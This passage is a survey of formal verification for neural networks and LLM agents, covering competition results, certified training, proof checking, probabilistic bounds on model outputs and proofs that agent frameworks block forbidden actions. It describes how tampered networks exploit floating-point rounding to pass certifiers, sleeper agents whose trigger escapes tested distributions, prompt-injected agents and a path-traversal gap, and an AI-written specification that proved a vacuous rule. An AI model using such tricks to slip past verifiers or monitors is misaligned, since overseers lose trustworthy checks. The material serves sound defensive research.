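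Some of the answers in the "proofs" column aren't proofs. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, looks for the extremes and reports "proved" if none breaks the specification. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". The competition found two of them wrong and awarded points for the other 204.

Even the penalty of 150 points has a limited effect, because a tool's score on a set of problems can't fall below zero. NeuralSAT gave 86 wrong answers on one sentence-classification set, but this lowered its final score by at most 100 points, and it still came fourth. Agate's 955 errors are less alarming than they look, because its developer traced the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out.

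### Large and small networks

The largest network in the competition, VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters and classifies ordinary-sized photographs. Its 18 specifications allow changes to anything from a single pixel to all 150,528 colour values, and α,β-CROWN proved every one. The vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters in two or three layers, with three attention heads each. Their proposers had to shrink them and replace one standard component to make verification feasible. The winner still left 77 of the 200 checks unsettled, with ε at just 1/255 and 100 seconds allowed per check.

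So a network almost 2,000 times larger was easier to verify, at least on these specifications. Difficulty depends on how much of the network can change its behavior within the allowed range. A change to one pixel leaves most ReLU units fixed on or off, so the verifier can treat them as linear. A transformer also multiplies input-dependent values together, and straight lines fit these products less well. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the transformer checks exclude images that a simple bound method could verify. Still, a buyer can learn very little from a headline such as "138 million parameters verified" without the specification.

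### The price in accuracy

Ordinary networks classify well over 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range can usually make them fail on almost all of those images. To get networks that verifiers can handle, researchers use certified training, which calculates bounds like those above during training and penalises the network when the bounds are loose or allow a wrong answer. This makes robustness easier to prove but usually makes the network less accurate.

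Ladner and colleagues report figures for six networks trained in this way, which the proposer describes as state of the art. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to verify each of 10,000 test images per network. Four of the networks show the pattern.

| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
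| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

At 8/255, the network misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered test images. More than a third of the images it classifies correctly lack a proof of stability, and the verifier ran out of time on only a few of those. For at least 20% of all test images, the network classifies the original correctly, but the verifier found a small change that makes the network misclassify it.

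Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. At 2/255, the wide network is more accurate than the normal one but has a lower certified accuracy. A verifier with unlimited time might reverse the order of their certified accuracies, since settling the remaining images could put the wide network's anywhere between 60% and 75%. The 2,994 unsettled checks across the six networks took about 35 days of computing time.

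The 35.49% figure also describes a fixed set of test photographs. Each proof covers only the images near one photograph, so for new pictures the figure is an estimate that holds as long as they resemble the test set. A product could instead check each picture as it arrives, but the check would have to take milliseconds, and the user would have to decide what the system should do when the check fails.

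### Proofs about exact numbers, networks that round

All these results assume that the verifier's model of the network matches the network that runs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used rounding to find real counterexamples to properties that two verifiers had reported as proved. Szász and colleagues, who built the digit classifier that fails when the precision changes, explain why more careful calculation by the verifier doesn't solve the problem. They distinguish theoretical soundness, where the verifier's bounds contain the exact mathematical output, from practical soundness, where the bounds contain whatever the deployed computer produces.

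The sum 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 illustrates the difference. A verifier that adds in this order has nothing to round, so its range for the sum is just 1, even if it rounds every bound outwards for safety. A deployed computer that adds the 1 before subtracting can get 0, which lies outside that range. A malicious builder can make the network subtract the sum from 1, which gives 0 on the verifier's computer and 1 on the customer's. If the network then multiplies the result by a large weight, it changes nothing during verification but overrides the right answer in use. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order of operations, as well as the ones that detect precision. They also argue that practical soundness takes far more computation.

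*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) gives the best evidence on how much rounding matters for networks that nobody has tampered with. The method it studies uses a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much the lead can change per unit of change in the image. If the lead is greater than L·ε, no image within ε can overturn it. For example, with a lead of 3, an L of 8 and an ε of 0.3, the lead can fall by at most 2.4. The estimate of L errs on the high side, which leaves some slack that might absorb the rounding.

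Murray attacked a certifier of this kind that has its own formal proof of correctness and computes in exact fractions. On three normally trained networks he found false certificates, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances people use, his search found none. He then altered the network for handwritten digits by adding 1,000,000 to the sum entering every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost entirely cancel, but 32-bit floating-point numbers just below a million are 1/16 apart, so the network's calculation loses fine detail. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. For a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same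 way, he found such images for 370 of the certificates, or 7.9%.

A company can probably disregard rounding at ordinary distances if it trains and verifies its own network, but not if it buys one from a supplier it doesn't trust, because the certifier can't distinguish an altered version from the original.

To fix this, Murray calculates the most that rounding can change the lead anywhere within the allowed distance, and requires that much extra lead. His certifier rejected every false certificate from the attacks, and takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop. For the digit network, certified accuracy fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. For CIFAR-10 it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, although measuring the network's actual rounding errors before deployment raised it to 27.52%. The certifier could not certify any images at 16-bit precision, which many deployed networks use to save memory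 and time.

Few other tools account for rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic. Another option is to translate the network into ordinary code and use software verifiers, which model rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight of them on 912 problems. The most successful set-up answered 375 correctly and 69 wrongly, while another tool made no errors but answered only 162.

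Rounding also makes it hard to say when a counterexample is real. Earlier competitions accepted one that violated the specification by a tiny margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers ran it through one fixed version of a standard program. If the output fell short of what a counterexample required by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the result could not count against a tool that had claimed a proof, so contradictory answers can still both score. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule gives borderline cases an answer that holds on every computer.

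### Checking the verifiers

Ordinary bugs in verifiers can also cause false proofs. Verifiers can run to more than 20,000 lines of code, and Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* that they usually supply no evidence when they report that a property is proved.

Researchers can catch such bugs by giving verifiers problems with known answers. For *SoundnessBench* (2024), they trained networks to be wrong at 206 chosen points and robust almost everywhere else, so that a quick attack would not find the errors. The benchmark exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer, and NeuralSAT gave eight of its own, on a similar set proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. SuperSimple made all 14 of its errors on another set, which turned logic puzzles with known solutions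 into networks.

Testing a verifier on problems with known answers can reveal faults, but it doesn't show that a particular result is correct. For that, the verifier has to produce a proof that a simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes how Marabou does this. The proof is a tree that follows the verifier's splits. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers for its linear constraints. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding the results gives an obvious contradiction. For example, if a branch requires x1 ≤ 1, x2 ≤ 1 and x1 + x2 ≥ 3, adding the first two gives x1 + x2 ≤ 2, which contradicts the third, so the multipliers are all 1. The checker only has to go through the tree and do this arithmetic. If a rounding error has made the proof invalid, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

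The checker needs to be trustworthy too. Cordeiro and colleagues note that Marabou's original checker was part of Marabou itself. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) rewrote it in a language that supports machine-checked proofs and proved it correct. Duong and colleagues designed a proof format that different verifiers can share, along with a checking algorithm that they also proved correct. In *PICID*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) used an existing standard format so that an independent checker can read their tool's proofs, and the tool produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases. Researchers have also begun proving parts of the verifiers themselves correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026), for example, covers the code that divides up the problem.

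The main obstacle is the size of the proofs, which grow with the verifier's search. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about making them smaller. No method is likely to keep proofs short in every case, because that would settle a major open question in complexity theory by showing that NP equals coNP, which most experts doubt. The competition's organisers want to require proofs eventually, but did not in 2026. Checking a proof removes the need to trust the verifier, but it doesn't close the implementation gap. If the proof is about exact arithmetic, even a perfect checker will confirm it for Murray's altered network as well as for the original.

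### Fog, camera angles and forged signs

Light fog is outside the guarantee. If haze replaces 10% of each pixel's colour with a light grey of 200, a black pixel goes from 0 to 20, more than twice what 8/255 allows. The network may well handle fog correctly, but the proof gives no reason to think so. An engineer could instead describe fog with a formula that has one adjustable number for its density, and verify the network for every density in a range. The 2026 competition had a similar set of problems, in which a second network slants handwritten digits by varying amounts. Several tools settled all 72 checks, proving 64 and finding counterexamples to the other 8. These proofs cover only the distortions that the second network can produce. Likewise, the value of a proof about fog would depend on how closely the formula matches real fog.

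Proving that a classifier is stable under camera movement is hard, because shifting an image slightly can change pixels at the edge of an object from black to white. In one set of competition problems, about robots that recognise objects indoors, the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. The best tools proved 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples in 6. These movements are far smaller than the change in a robot's view between one picture and the next as it drives past a chair.

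The competition produced no proofs for traffic-sign classifiers. It tested three compact networks, which classified between 82% and 96% of German test signs correctly. The problems allowed changes of 1 to 15 steps per colour value. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 cases, and no tool settled the rest. These networks restrict most or all of their weights to +1 or −1 to save power, so other designs might do better.

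But even a perfect result would not help with a forged sign. If someone puts up a well-made 80 km/h sign on a street with a limit of 30, a robust classifier will correctly report 80, even with faint noise in the image. Whether the car should act on the sign depends on a map, the other signs nearby and the look of the street, none of which appear in a specification about pixels.

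## What can be proved about a language model

Researchers could write down precise requirements for aircraft networks and image classifiers. People who use a language model mostly want things that are harder to specify, such as answers that are true and harmless. No formula picks out the harmless answers, because harm can depend on facts that are not in the text. The same paragraph about growing bacteria can help a student or a poisoner. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) leaves truthfulness and deception out of its proofs. Researchers therefore prove substitute properties, as they do for image classifiers.

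### Sentences in a box

Local robustness needs a measure of distance, but words have no built-in distance between them. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, use embeddings to supply one. An embedding program turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings usually get similar numbers.

safeNLP, one of the problem sets in the verification competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, represents each sentence as an embedding of 30 numbers. A small classifier then sorts the sentence into one of two classes. For example, one class might be questions that ask whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other everything else. To write a specification, the researchers take a sentence, produce variants with typos, swapped words or new phrasing, and embed them all. They draw a box around the resulting points, which gives each of the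 30 numbers a lowest and a highest value. The verifier must then prove that the classifier gives the same class everywhere in the box. The bound propagation methods used on image classifiers also work here.

The box contains the variants that the researchers used to draw it, along with any other sentence whose 30 numbers fall within its ranges, whatever that sentence means. It excludes any paraphrase with even one number outside those ranges. Most of the box matches no sentence. It has more than a billion corners, and the researchers draw it around far fewer variants. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between geometry and meaning the embedding gap. The proof also does not cover the embedding program, which is usually a much larger network than the classifier.

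A question phrased in a new way may therefore fall outside the box, and an attacker will try to write one that does. The verified network only sorts sentences. Verifying the network that writes the answers is a separate and far harder problem.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Most verifiers work from a network's weights without using any explanation of how it solves its task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by first working out what the network does. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had a single layer with one attention head, a component that takes a weighted average of information from different positions in the input.

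The networks had all learned much the same method. The attention head gives larger numbers more weight, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to into the output. Nearly all the weight goes to 40 when the input is 40, 30, 30, 30, but only about 53% does when the input is 40, 39, 39, 39.

Gross and colleagues could prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on all 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. This soon becomes impossible for longer inputs, because each additional number multiplies the work by 64. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes an average. If the network is right on certain simple inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on inputs that mix them. For example, the proof covers 40, 12, 25, 31 by checking inputs such as 40, 12, 12, 31 and 40, 25, 25, 31. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the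 network with simpler approximations and bound the resulting error.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple inputs | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Avoid listing even those | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Also approximate two parts, with careful error limits | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| The same, with crude error limits | 2^22 | 0.0003% |

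The second proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The last row shows the problem with approximating further. Each approximation leaves a small error that looks like noise, and unless somebody can explain why the errors cancel, the proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the same direction. A hundred random errors of size 1 typically add up to about 10, but the worst case is 100, and the gap widens with every layer. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why the errors stay small.

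Even the 95.31% is an average over inputs chosen uniformly at random. The model could still give wrong answers on almost 800,000 inputs, and an attacker who found them could send only those. Retraining changes the weights, so it requires a new calculation, though the same proof method worked on all 151 networks.

The original method required researchers to write a proof by hand for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of a few features. The experiments used a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The method gave meaningful bounds for individual layers, but for the whole model the error terms were so large that the bound ruled nothing out.

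Many published claims about what goes on inside language models are based on similar stand-in networks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests how stable these networks are. In one example, a stand-in's strongest features for a request concern growing a pathogen. After a minor change of wording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through. The paper then uses verifiers to bound how far a stand-in can differ from the part of the model it replaces. It does this one layer at a time, because the verifiers do not yet scale to the whole of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019.

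*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers all 12 layers of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It certifies that the model's top-ranked next token (a word or piece of a word) stays the same under small changes to the embedded input. For changes within a distance of 0.002, it certified 40% of 50 samples. Replacing one word with another usually moves the input much further than that. The method estimates one of its bounds by sampling and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of samples, but some of the certificates were false. With a factor of 2, checks found no false certificates, which is good evidence that they are correct but not a proof.

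### Bounds on short answers

BEAVER can handle much larger models because it doesn't analyse their layers. It bounds the probability that a model's answer to one prompt obeys a rule, which is a program that returns pass or fail for the finished answer.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities the model gives each of its tokens in turn. BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers and always works next on the most likely one it has not resolved. It keeps separate running totals of the probability of finished answers that pass and those that fail.

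Suppose the rule forbids private email addresses. The model starts its answer with "Sorry" with probability 0.6, with "bob" with probability 0.3, and with something else the rest of the time. After "Sorry" it stops with probability 0.9, so the probability of this passing answer is 0.54. After "bob" it completes Bob's address and stops with probability 0.8, so the probability of this failing answer is 0.24. The other 0.22 is unresolved, so the true probability of passing is between 0.54 and 0.76, and further search can only narrow that range.

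Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each rule they used 300 prompts, each combining an ordinary request with an instruction meant to make the model misbehave. They classed a prompt as risky if the bounds showed that the model breaks the rule more than 10% of the time, as safe if the bounds showed that it does not, and as open otherwise. Each prompt took about two minutes.

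| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / open | Insecure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3-30B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

This is the only method in this section that gives proofs about models of a size that companies use. But "toxic" here means that another neural network, Detoxify, gave the text a score of at least 0.5, so dangerous advice in polite language would not count as toxic. "Insecure" means that the code matched a pattern on a list.

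BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts for toxicity as a baseline that samples answers. That baseline is weak because it only adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers sampled. Ordinary statistics would do much better. The budget of 2,500 network runs is enough to generate 78 answers of 32 tokens, and if none of them broke the rule, the failure rate would be below 4% with 95% confidence. BEAVER adds a bound with no chance of sampling error. It may not catch failures rarer than 4%, because in the toxicity tests between about a fifth and two fifths of the probability stayed unresolved on average, depending on the model.

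The main obstacle is length. The answers in these tests had at most 16 or 32 tokens, which is a sentence or two. BEAVER stopped once every unresolved answer had a probability below a set tolerance, which was 0.001 for toxicity and code. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step, the probability of even its most likely answer falls below 0.001 after 66 tokens. BEAVER would therefore stop before resolving any answer as long as a page.

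The bounds also hold only for the exact prompt and weights, and only when tokens are drawn at the probabilities the model computes. If a user adds a sentence or a company fine-tunes the model, someone has to run the check again. For models that write out their reasoning before they answer, BEAVER covers only the answer that follows one particular chain of reasoning. When two such models wrote code, Wadhwa and colleagues found that the chains of reasoning often contained a draft that passed the security rule. The final answer was still risky for 22% of those chains in one model and 49% in the other.

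### Statistical guarantees over many prompts

To cover more than one prompt, researchers use statistical guarantees over a stated distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues derived such guarantees from BEAVER's results. A prompt is risky for a model if the model responds to it with an address from a leaked set of company emails more than 10% of the time. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their privacy distribution are risky for each of the five models.

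*How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (2025) applies the idea to whole conversations. Its method, C3LLM, links questions with similar meanings in a graph and randomly samples a series of them. The model being tested answers them, and a second model judges whether any answer is harmful. One version of the sampling picks questions independently, another follows the links, and a third adapts to refusals. According to the paper, the worst model had a certified failure rate of at least 70% under one of these versions.

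*Lumos* (2025) provides a programming language for writing down such distributions, so that others can see exactly which prompts a certificate covers. In a test on driving scenes, it showed with high confidence that Qwen-VL, a model that takes images and text, responds safely at most 10% of the time for right turns in the rain.

Both headline results show problems with the models, which takes fewer assumptions than showing that a model is safe. If a model fails 70% of the time on a plausible set of conversations, it has a problem, whatever other users ask. A certificate of safety depends much more on how the model is used. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts from the stated distribution. If real users send those particular prompts 20 times as often, the failure rate is 20%. An attacker doesn't need to know which prompts fail, because 300 random prompts from the stated distribution have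 a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Any mistakes in judging the answers also affect these figures.

Guarantees also weaken as conversations get longer. If we know only that each turn has at least a 99% chance of being safe, whatever came before, we can guarantee only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that 100 turns are all safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) gets better bounds by grouping similar conversation states and tracking how the margin of safety changes between turns. This helps if the margin persists, but an attacker in a long conversation will try to reduce it.

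The model can also behave differently outside the tested distribution. Moon and Varshney cite experiments with sleeper agents, which are models that researchers trained to misbehave only in certain contexts. The misbehaviour survived standard safety training. A statistical certificate for such a model can be correct and still not reveal the misbehaviour if the trigger never appears in the tested distribution.

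### Three impossibility arguments

Some theorists argue that better tools will not help, because mathematics rules out verifying AI in general. The oldest result behind this view is Rice's theorem, from 1953, which concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written. If some programs have a given property of behavior and others lack it, no single program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

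The proof relies on Turing's result that no program can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. If there were a perfect checker for the property "never prints a forbidden word", we could use it to decide whether any program Q stops. We would build a new program that runs Q with its output hidden and then prints a forbidden word, and check that program instead. It has the property exactly when Q never stops. This contradicts Turing's result, so the checker can't exist.

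Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is sound and complete for all programs. It allows a sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", and a complete verifier that handles a limited class of programs. A language model with a fixed maximum length for prompts and answers belongs to such a class because it has finitely many possible inputs and always stops. In principle, a computer could check every case. Wadhwa and colleagues note that with a length limit and a tolerance of zero, BEAVER would eventually compute the exact probability for a prompt. In practice, there are too many prompts to check, since GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10^94 prompts of just 20 tokens. Rice's theorem applies more directly to an agent that can write and run its own programs, because the agent's behaviour includes whatever those programs do.

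Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a broader claim. Hasan bundles an input, the system's output and a policy into one string x, and writes P(x) for "the output satisfies the policy on this input". The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, so it is low for a million zeros and high for random digits. The theorem concerns any sound system of proof whose proofs a computer can list. For all large enough n, the system cannot prove any statement of the form

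P(x) and K(x) > n.

If the system could prove statements of the form K(x) > n for arbitrarily large n, a small program could search through all proofs until it found one for a given n, and then print that x. The program consists of a fixed set of instructions plus the number n, which takes about log n digits. For large n, the program is a description of x shorter than n, which contradicts K(x) > n.

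For some policies, a fixed verifier can certify every compliant case, however complex. If the policy is that a car's chosen speed must be below 50, a program only has to read the speed, however complicated the camera image that comes with it. Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem rules out proving that a case is both compliant and above that complexity, while a verifier only has to prove that it is compliant. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that the complexity part is unprovable by itself.

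As a remedy, Hasan proposes attaching a proof of compliance to each output. This can be a good design, but the theorem is no special reason to adopt it, because if a compliant output had no proof in the system, there would be no proof to attach.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that a system cannot have all three of the properties in their title. The result depends on their definitions:

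- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer.
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

In the simplest version of the proof, a system A judges whether programs always stop. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A answers that the program stops, the program runs forever. Otherwise, it stops at once. If A is safe, it can't answer that the program stops, because that answer would be false. So the program does stop, and anyone who trusts A to be safe can prove this in a few lines. A can never give this correct answer, so by their definition it is not an AGI. They prove similar results for planning and for finding paths through graphs, and for systems that give accurate probabilities instead of certain answers.

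The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on deployment. "Safe" here means never wrong, and a system can decline to answer a puzzle about itself without harming anyone. A different system could solve the puzzle, and so could A if its own safety were added as an assumption. That version of A would face another puzzle of the same kind. People have a similar limit, since nobody can correctly say "I will never say this sentence". Panigrahy and Sharan note that practical definitions of safety and trust may avoid the conflict.

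### Designing a model for proof

The standard reply to arguments from undecidability is that they concern arbitrary programs, and engineers can choose which programs to build. For example, the developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, wrote the kernel and its proof to fit each other, and simplified the code where the proof required it.

This is a good answer to Rice's theorem, but it doesn't fit trained models well. Training, rather than a programmer, sets a language model's weights. It selects them for predicting text, and nothing in the process favours weights whose properties have short proofs. Developers can make training favour such weights, as certified training does for image classifiers, but this greatly reduces accuracy. Wadhwa and colleagues likewise warn that building safety into a model's design or training can significantly reduce its capabilities.

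The 2026 work on interpretability gives some grounds for optimism. Ladner and Althoff retrained one of GPT-2's stand-in networks with a method that rewards tight verified bounds. This cut the proved limit on the stand-in's error by about 90% and made it simpler, with 81% fewer active features. In the story-writing model, a single feature accounted for 30% of a unit's activity on average. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised that share to 60%, with almost no loss in the description's accuracy.

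In both cases, though, the researchers redesigned only the network that describes the language model, not the language model itself. Ladner and Althoff could still prove that only two or three of their network's 20 strongest features survive a change of wording. They think GPT-2 itself is the likely reason, since replacing a single word with a synonym changed its prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. Fixing that would require training a language model for provability from the start and accepting the trade-offs, and it would still require a specification of what the model should write.

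The reply works much better for the ordinary software between a model and the outside world. Engineers write that software line by line, and they can specify which actions it allows, such as which files an agent may delete, without having to define what makes a sentence harmless.

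## Software proved to block an agent's forbidden actions

An agentic framework, the software that connects a language model to its tools, can have serious bugs. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) cites a study of 11 frameworks that found 19 flaws that could each let an attacker run code on someone else's machine.

Moon and Varshney propose containment verification, which means proving that the framework blocks forbidden actions whatever the language model does. They represent the model as a procedure with a specified return type but no code, so the proof must cover every value of that type at every step. It therefore holds equally for a well-behaved model, a model that an attacker has tricked and a random number generator.

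### An agent that may email only approved addresses

Suppose a company wants an agent to answer questions by email, but only to people on an approved list. The designers start with the typed action interface, which lists every action the framework accepts and the form each must take. This agent has two:

- Send(recipient, text)
- Stop

A small program called a parser turns the language model's output into one of these actions. If the action is Send and the recipient is on the list, the framework sends the text. Otherwise it sends nothing.

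The designers also need a policy on outside effects. Moon and Varshney write a policy as a condition on a single step, Π(s, a, e, s′). Here s is the framework's state before the step, a is the action, e is the effect on the outside world, and s′ is the state afterwards. For the email agent, e is either Sent(r, t), meaning that text t went to recipient r, or Nothing. The policy is:

If e is Sent(r, t), then r is on the list in s. The list is the same in s′ as in s.

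Without the second sentence, an agent that could edit the list might approve a stranger in one step and write to them in the next.

The number of possible messages is unlimited, but the proof covers them all by going through the kinds of action the agent can take. If the agent sends to someone on the list, e is Sent(r, t) with r on the list, as the policy requires. If it tries to send to anyone else, or stops, e is Nothing. None of the framework's code changes the list, so the policy holds every time.

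The proof shows that the agent cannot email strangers through Send. If an incoming email contains hidden instructions to forward customer records to a rival, and the language model follows them, the framework drops the outgoing message.

The policy permits any message to an approved person. The agent could tell the head of accounts that a supplier has new bank details, and the company might then pay a thief. It could also send one employee's medical records to another, or send the same message 10,000 times. A stricter policy could limit the number of messages, but it couldn't check whether they are true, because a policy can refer only to the action, the effect and the framework's state. The proof also covers nothing beyond the mail server, so it remains valid even if an approved mailbox automatically forwards everything to a stranger.

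### The theorem

The code of a real framework is much longer than the rule above, and a person reading it could easily miss a mistake. Moon and Varshney therefore use two descriptions. One, M, is an abstract model short enough to read. The other, I, describes the framework's operation in detail. They prove that M is safe and that I never does anything M could not do.

For the email agent, M's state could be the set of approved addresses, and I's state could be a staff table with an approval column. A relation R links a set to a table if the set contains exactly the addresses with "yes" in that column. A second relation, Q, links matching effects, such as sending the same text to the same recipient.

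Write s –a/e→ s′ for "in state s, action a can cause effect e and lead to state s′". Then I refines M if three conditions hold:

1. R links the two starting states.
2. Whenever R links s_M to s_I and the framework can take a step s_I –a/e_I→ s_I′, the abstract model can take a step s_M –a/e_M→ s_M′ with the same action, so that R links the new states and Q links the effects.
3. For every such pair of steps, if M's step satisfies its policy Π_M, then I's step satisfies its policy Π_I.

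Suppose a bug makes the framework treat a blank in the approval column as "yes". For an address with a blank, I sends the message, but M must do nothing because the address is not in its set. Condition 2 fails, so the verifier rejects the proof.

The soundness theorem has two premises: M satisfies Π_M at every step for every sequence of actions, and I refines M. It concludes that, however the language model chooses its actions,

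Π_I(s_i, a_i, e_i, s_{i+1}) holds for every step i ≥ 0.

In the proof, M receives the same actions that the language model gives I. M and I start in matching states by condition 1 and still match after each step by condition 2. M satisfies its policy on every sequence of actions, including this one, and condition 3 implies that the same holds for I. The proof treats the language model only as a source of actions, so its training and intentions don't affect the result.

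A corollary extends the result to the real world under the further assumption, which Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity, that every outside effect the agent can cause appears in I. The trusted base includes this assumption, the policy, the relations R and Q, the parser and the verification software, but not the language model.

### The PocketFlow experiment

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow workflow is a set of steps joined by labelled arrows, and the framework follows the arrow whose label matches the latest action. They gave it an interface with four types of action and enforced three rules:

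- The agent may read files only inside its workspace.
- It may call only approved tools.
- It may take only a fixed number of steps.

One workflow reads files, and the other looks up documents before it answers. Moon and Varshney ran each workflow twice, changing what the AI could see when it wrote the safety rules.

Claude models wrote the specifications, the formal descriptions of the framework and the proofs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. When a proof failed, the AI could repair the proof but not change the theorem. Dafny accepted all the final proofs, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through a workflow. Some of the checks on aircraft networks took days. The Dafny checks are much faster because they don't analyze the language model's internals, and the framework's decision logic is simple. Writing the proofs took more work than checking them, at 1.6 to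 3.4 million tokens per run.

The exact wording of the rules matters because an agent can obey a proved rule and still read a private file. The theorem counts a file as inside the workspace if its path begins with the workspace's path. If the workspace is /work, then /work/../private/pay.txt passes that test, although the two dots mean "go up one level" and the path leads to /private/pay.txt. The rule blocks this path only if other code works out the real location first. The framework that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* has a stricter check, which works out each file's real location and also rejects links that lead out of the workspace.

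Another gap is that Dafny translates the verified program into Python without proving the translation correct. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that their theorem is about the state machine, not the running Python. They tested the Python with mixtures of allowed and forbidden actions, and it recorded only allowed events. But a test that checks only the program's record can miss effects the program didn't record.

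*Stop Means Stop* (2026) measures a similar gap in other agent software. Its proof covers only the small piece of code that decides what to let through. The researchers ran that code alongside its formal model for 12 million operations and found no differences. With 95% confidence, the two therefore disagree on fewer than 1 in 4 million operations of the kind tested. The researchers describe this evidence as testing, not proof.

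### A rule about an empty list

The AI wrote its safety rules from a template with fields for files read, tools called and steps taken. Moon and Varshney ran each workflow twice, hiding the framework's code from the AI while it wrote the rules in one run and letting it see the code in the other. An AI that can see the code might describe what the code already does and present that as a requirement, and the code could never break such a rule.

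The document workflow kept a list of the documents the agent had read and a list of those it was allowed to read, but the template had no field for either. When the AI could not see the code, it used the template's "tools called" field for the documents read. The template's rule that every tool must be approved then required every document to be approved, as the workflow needed.

When the AI had access to the code, it correctly distinguished documents from tools and left the tool field unused. The specification still contained the rule about approved tools, but the rule now applied to a list that was always empty. Any rule about every item on an empty list is "vacuously true", just as someone with no children can truthfully say that all their children have degrees. None of the proved rules would have stopped the agent from reading a forbidden document.

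Dafny accepted this proof, which also passed three checks designed to catch bad specifications. One confirmed that the files were valid Dafny. The other two damaged the proof, by removing most of its content or adding a plausible mistake, and confirmed that Dafny then rejected it. This shows that some part of the specification is nontrivial, but not that every rule is. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that the list in each rule is non-empty in at least one situation the program can reach. That would catch a list that is always empty, but not a rule that is too weak.

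Hiding the code produced the better rule in this workflow, but one workflow is little evidence that it generally would. Someone also has to notice that "tools called" in the proof means "documents read" in the program.

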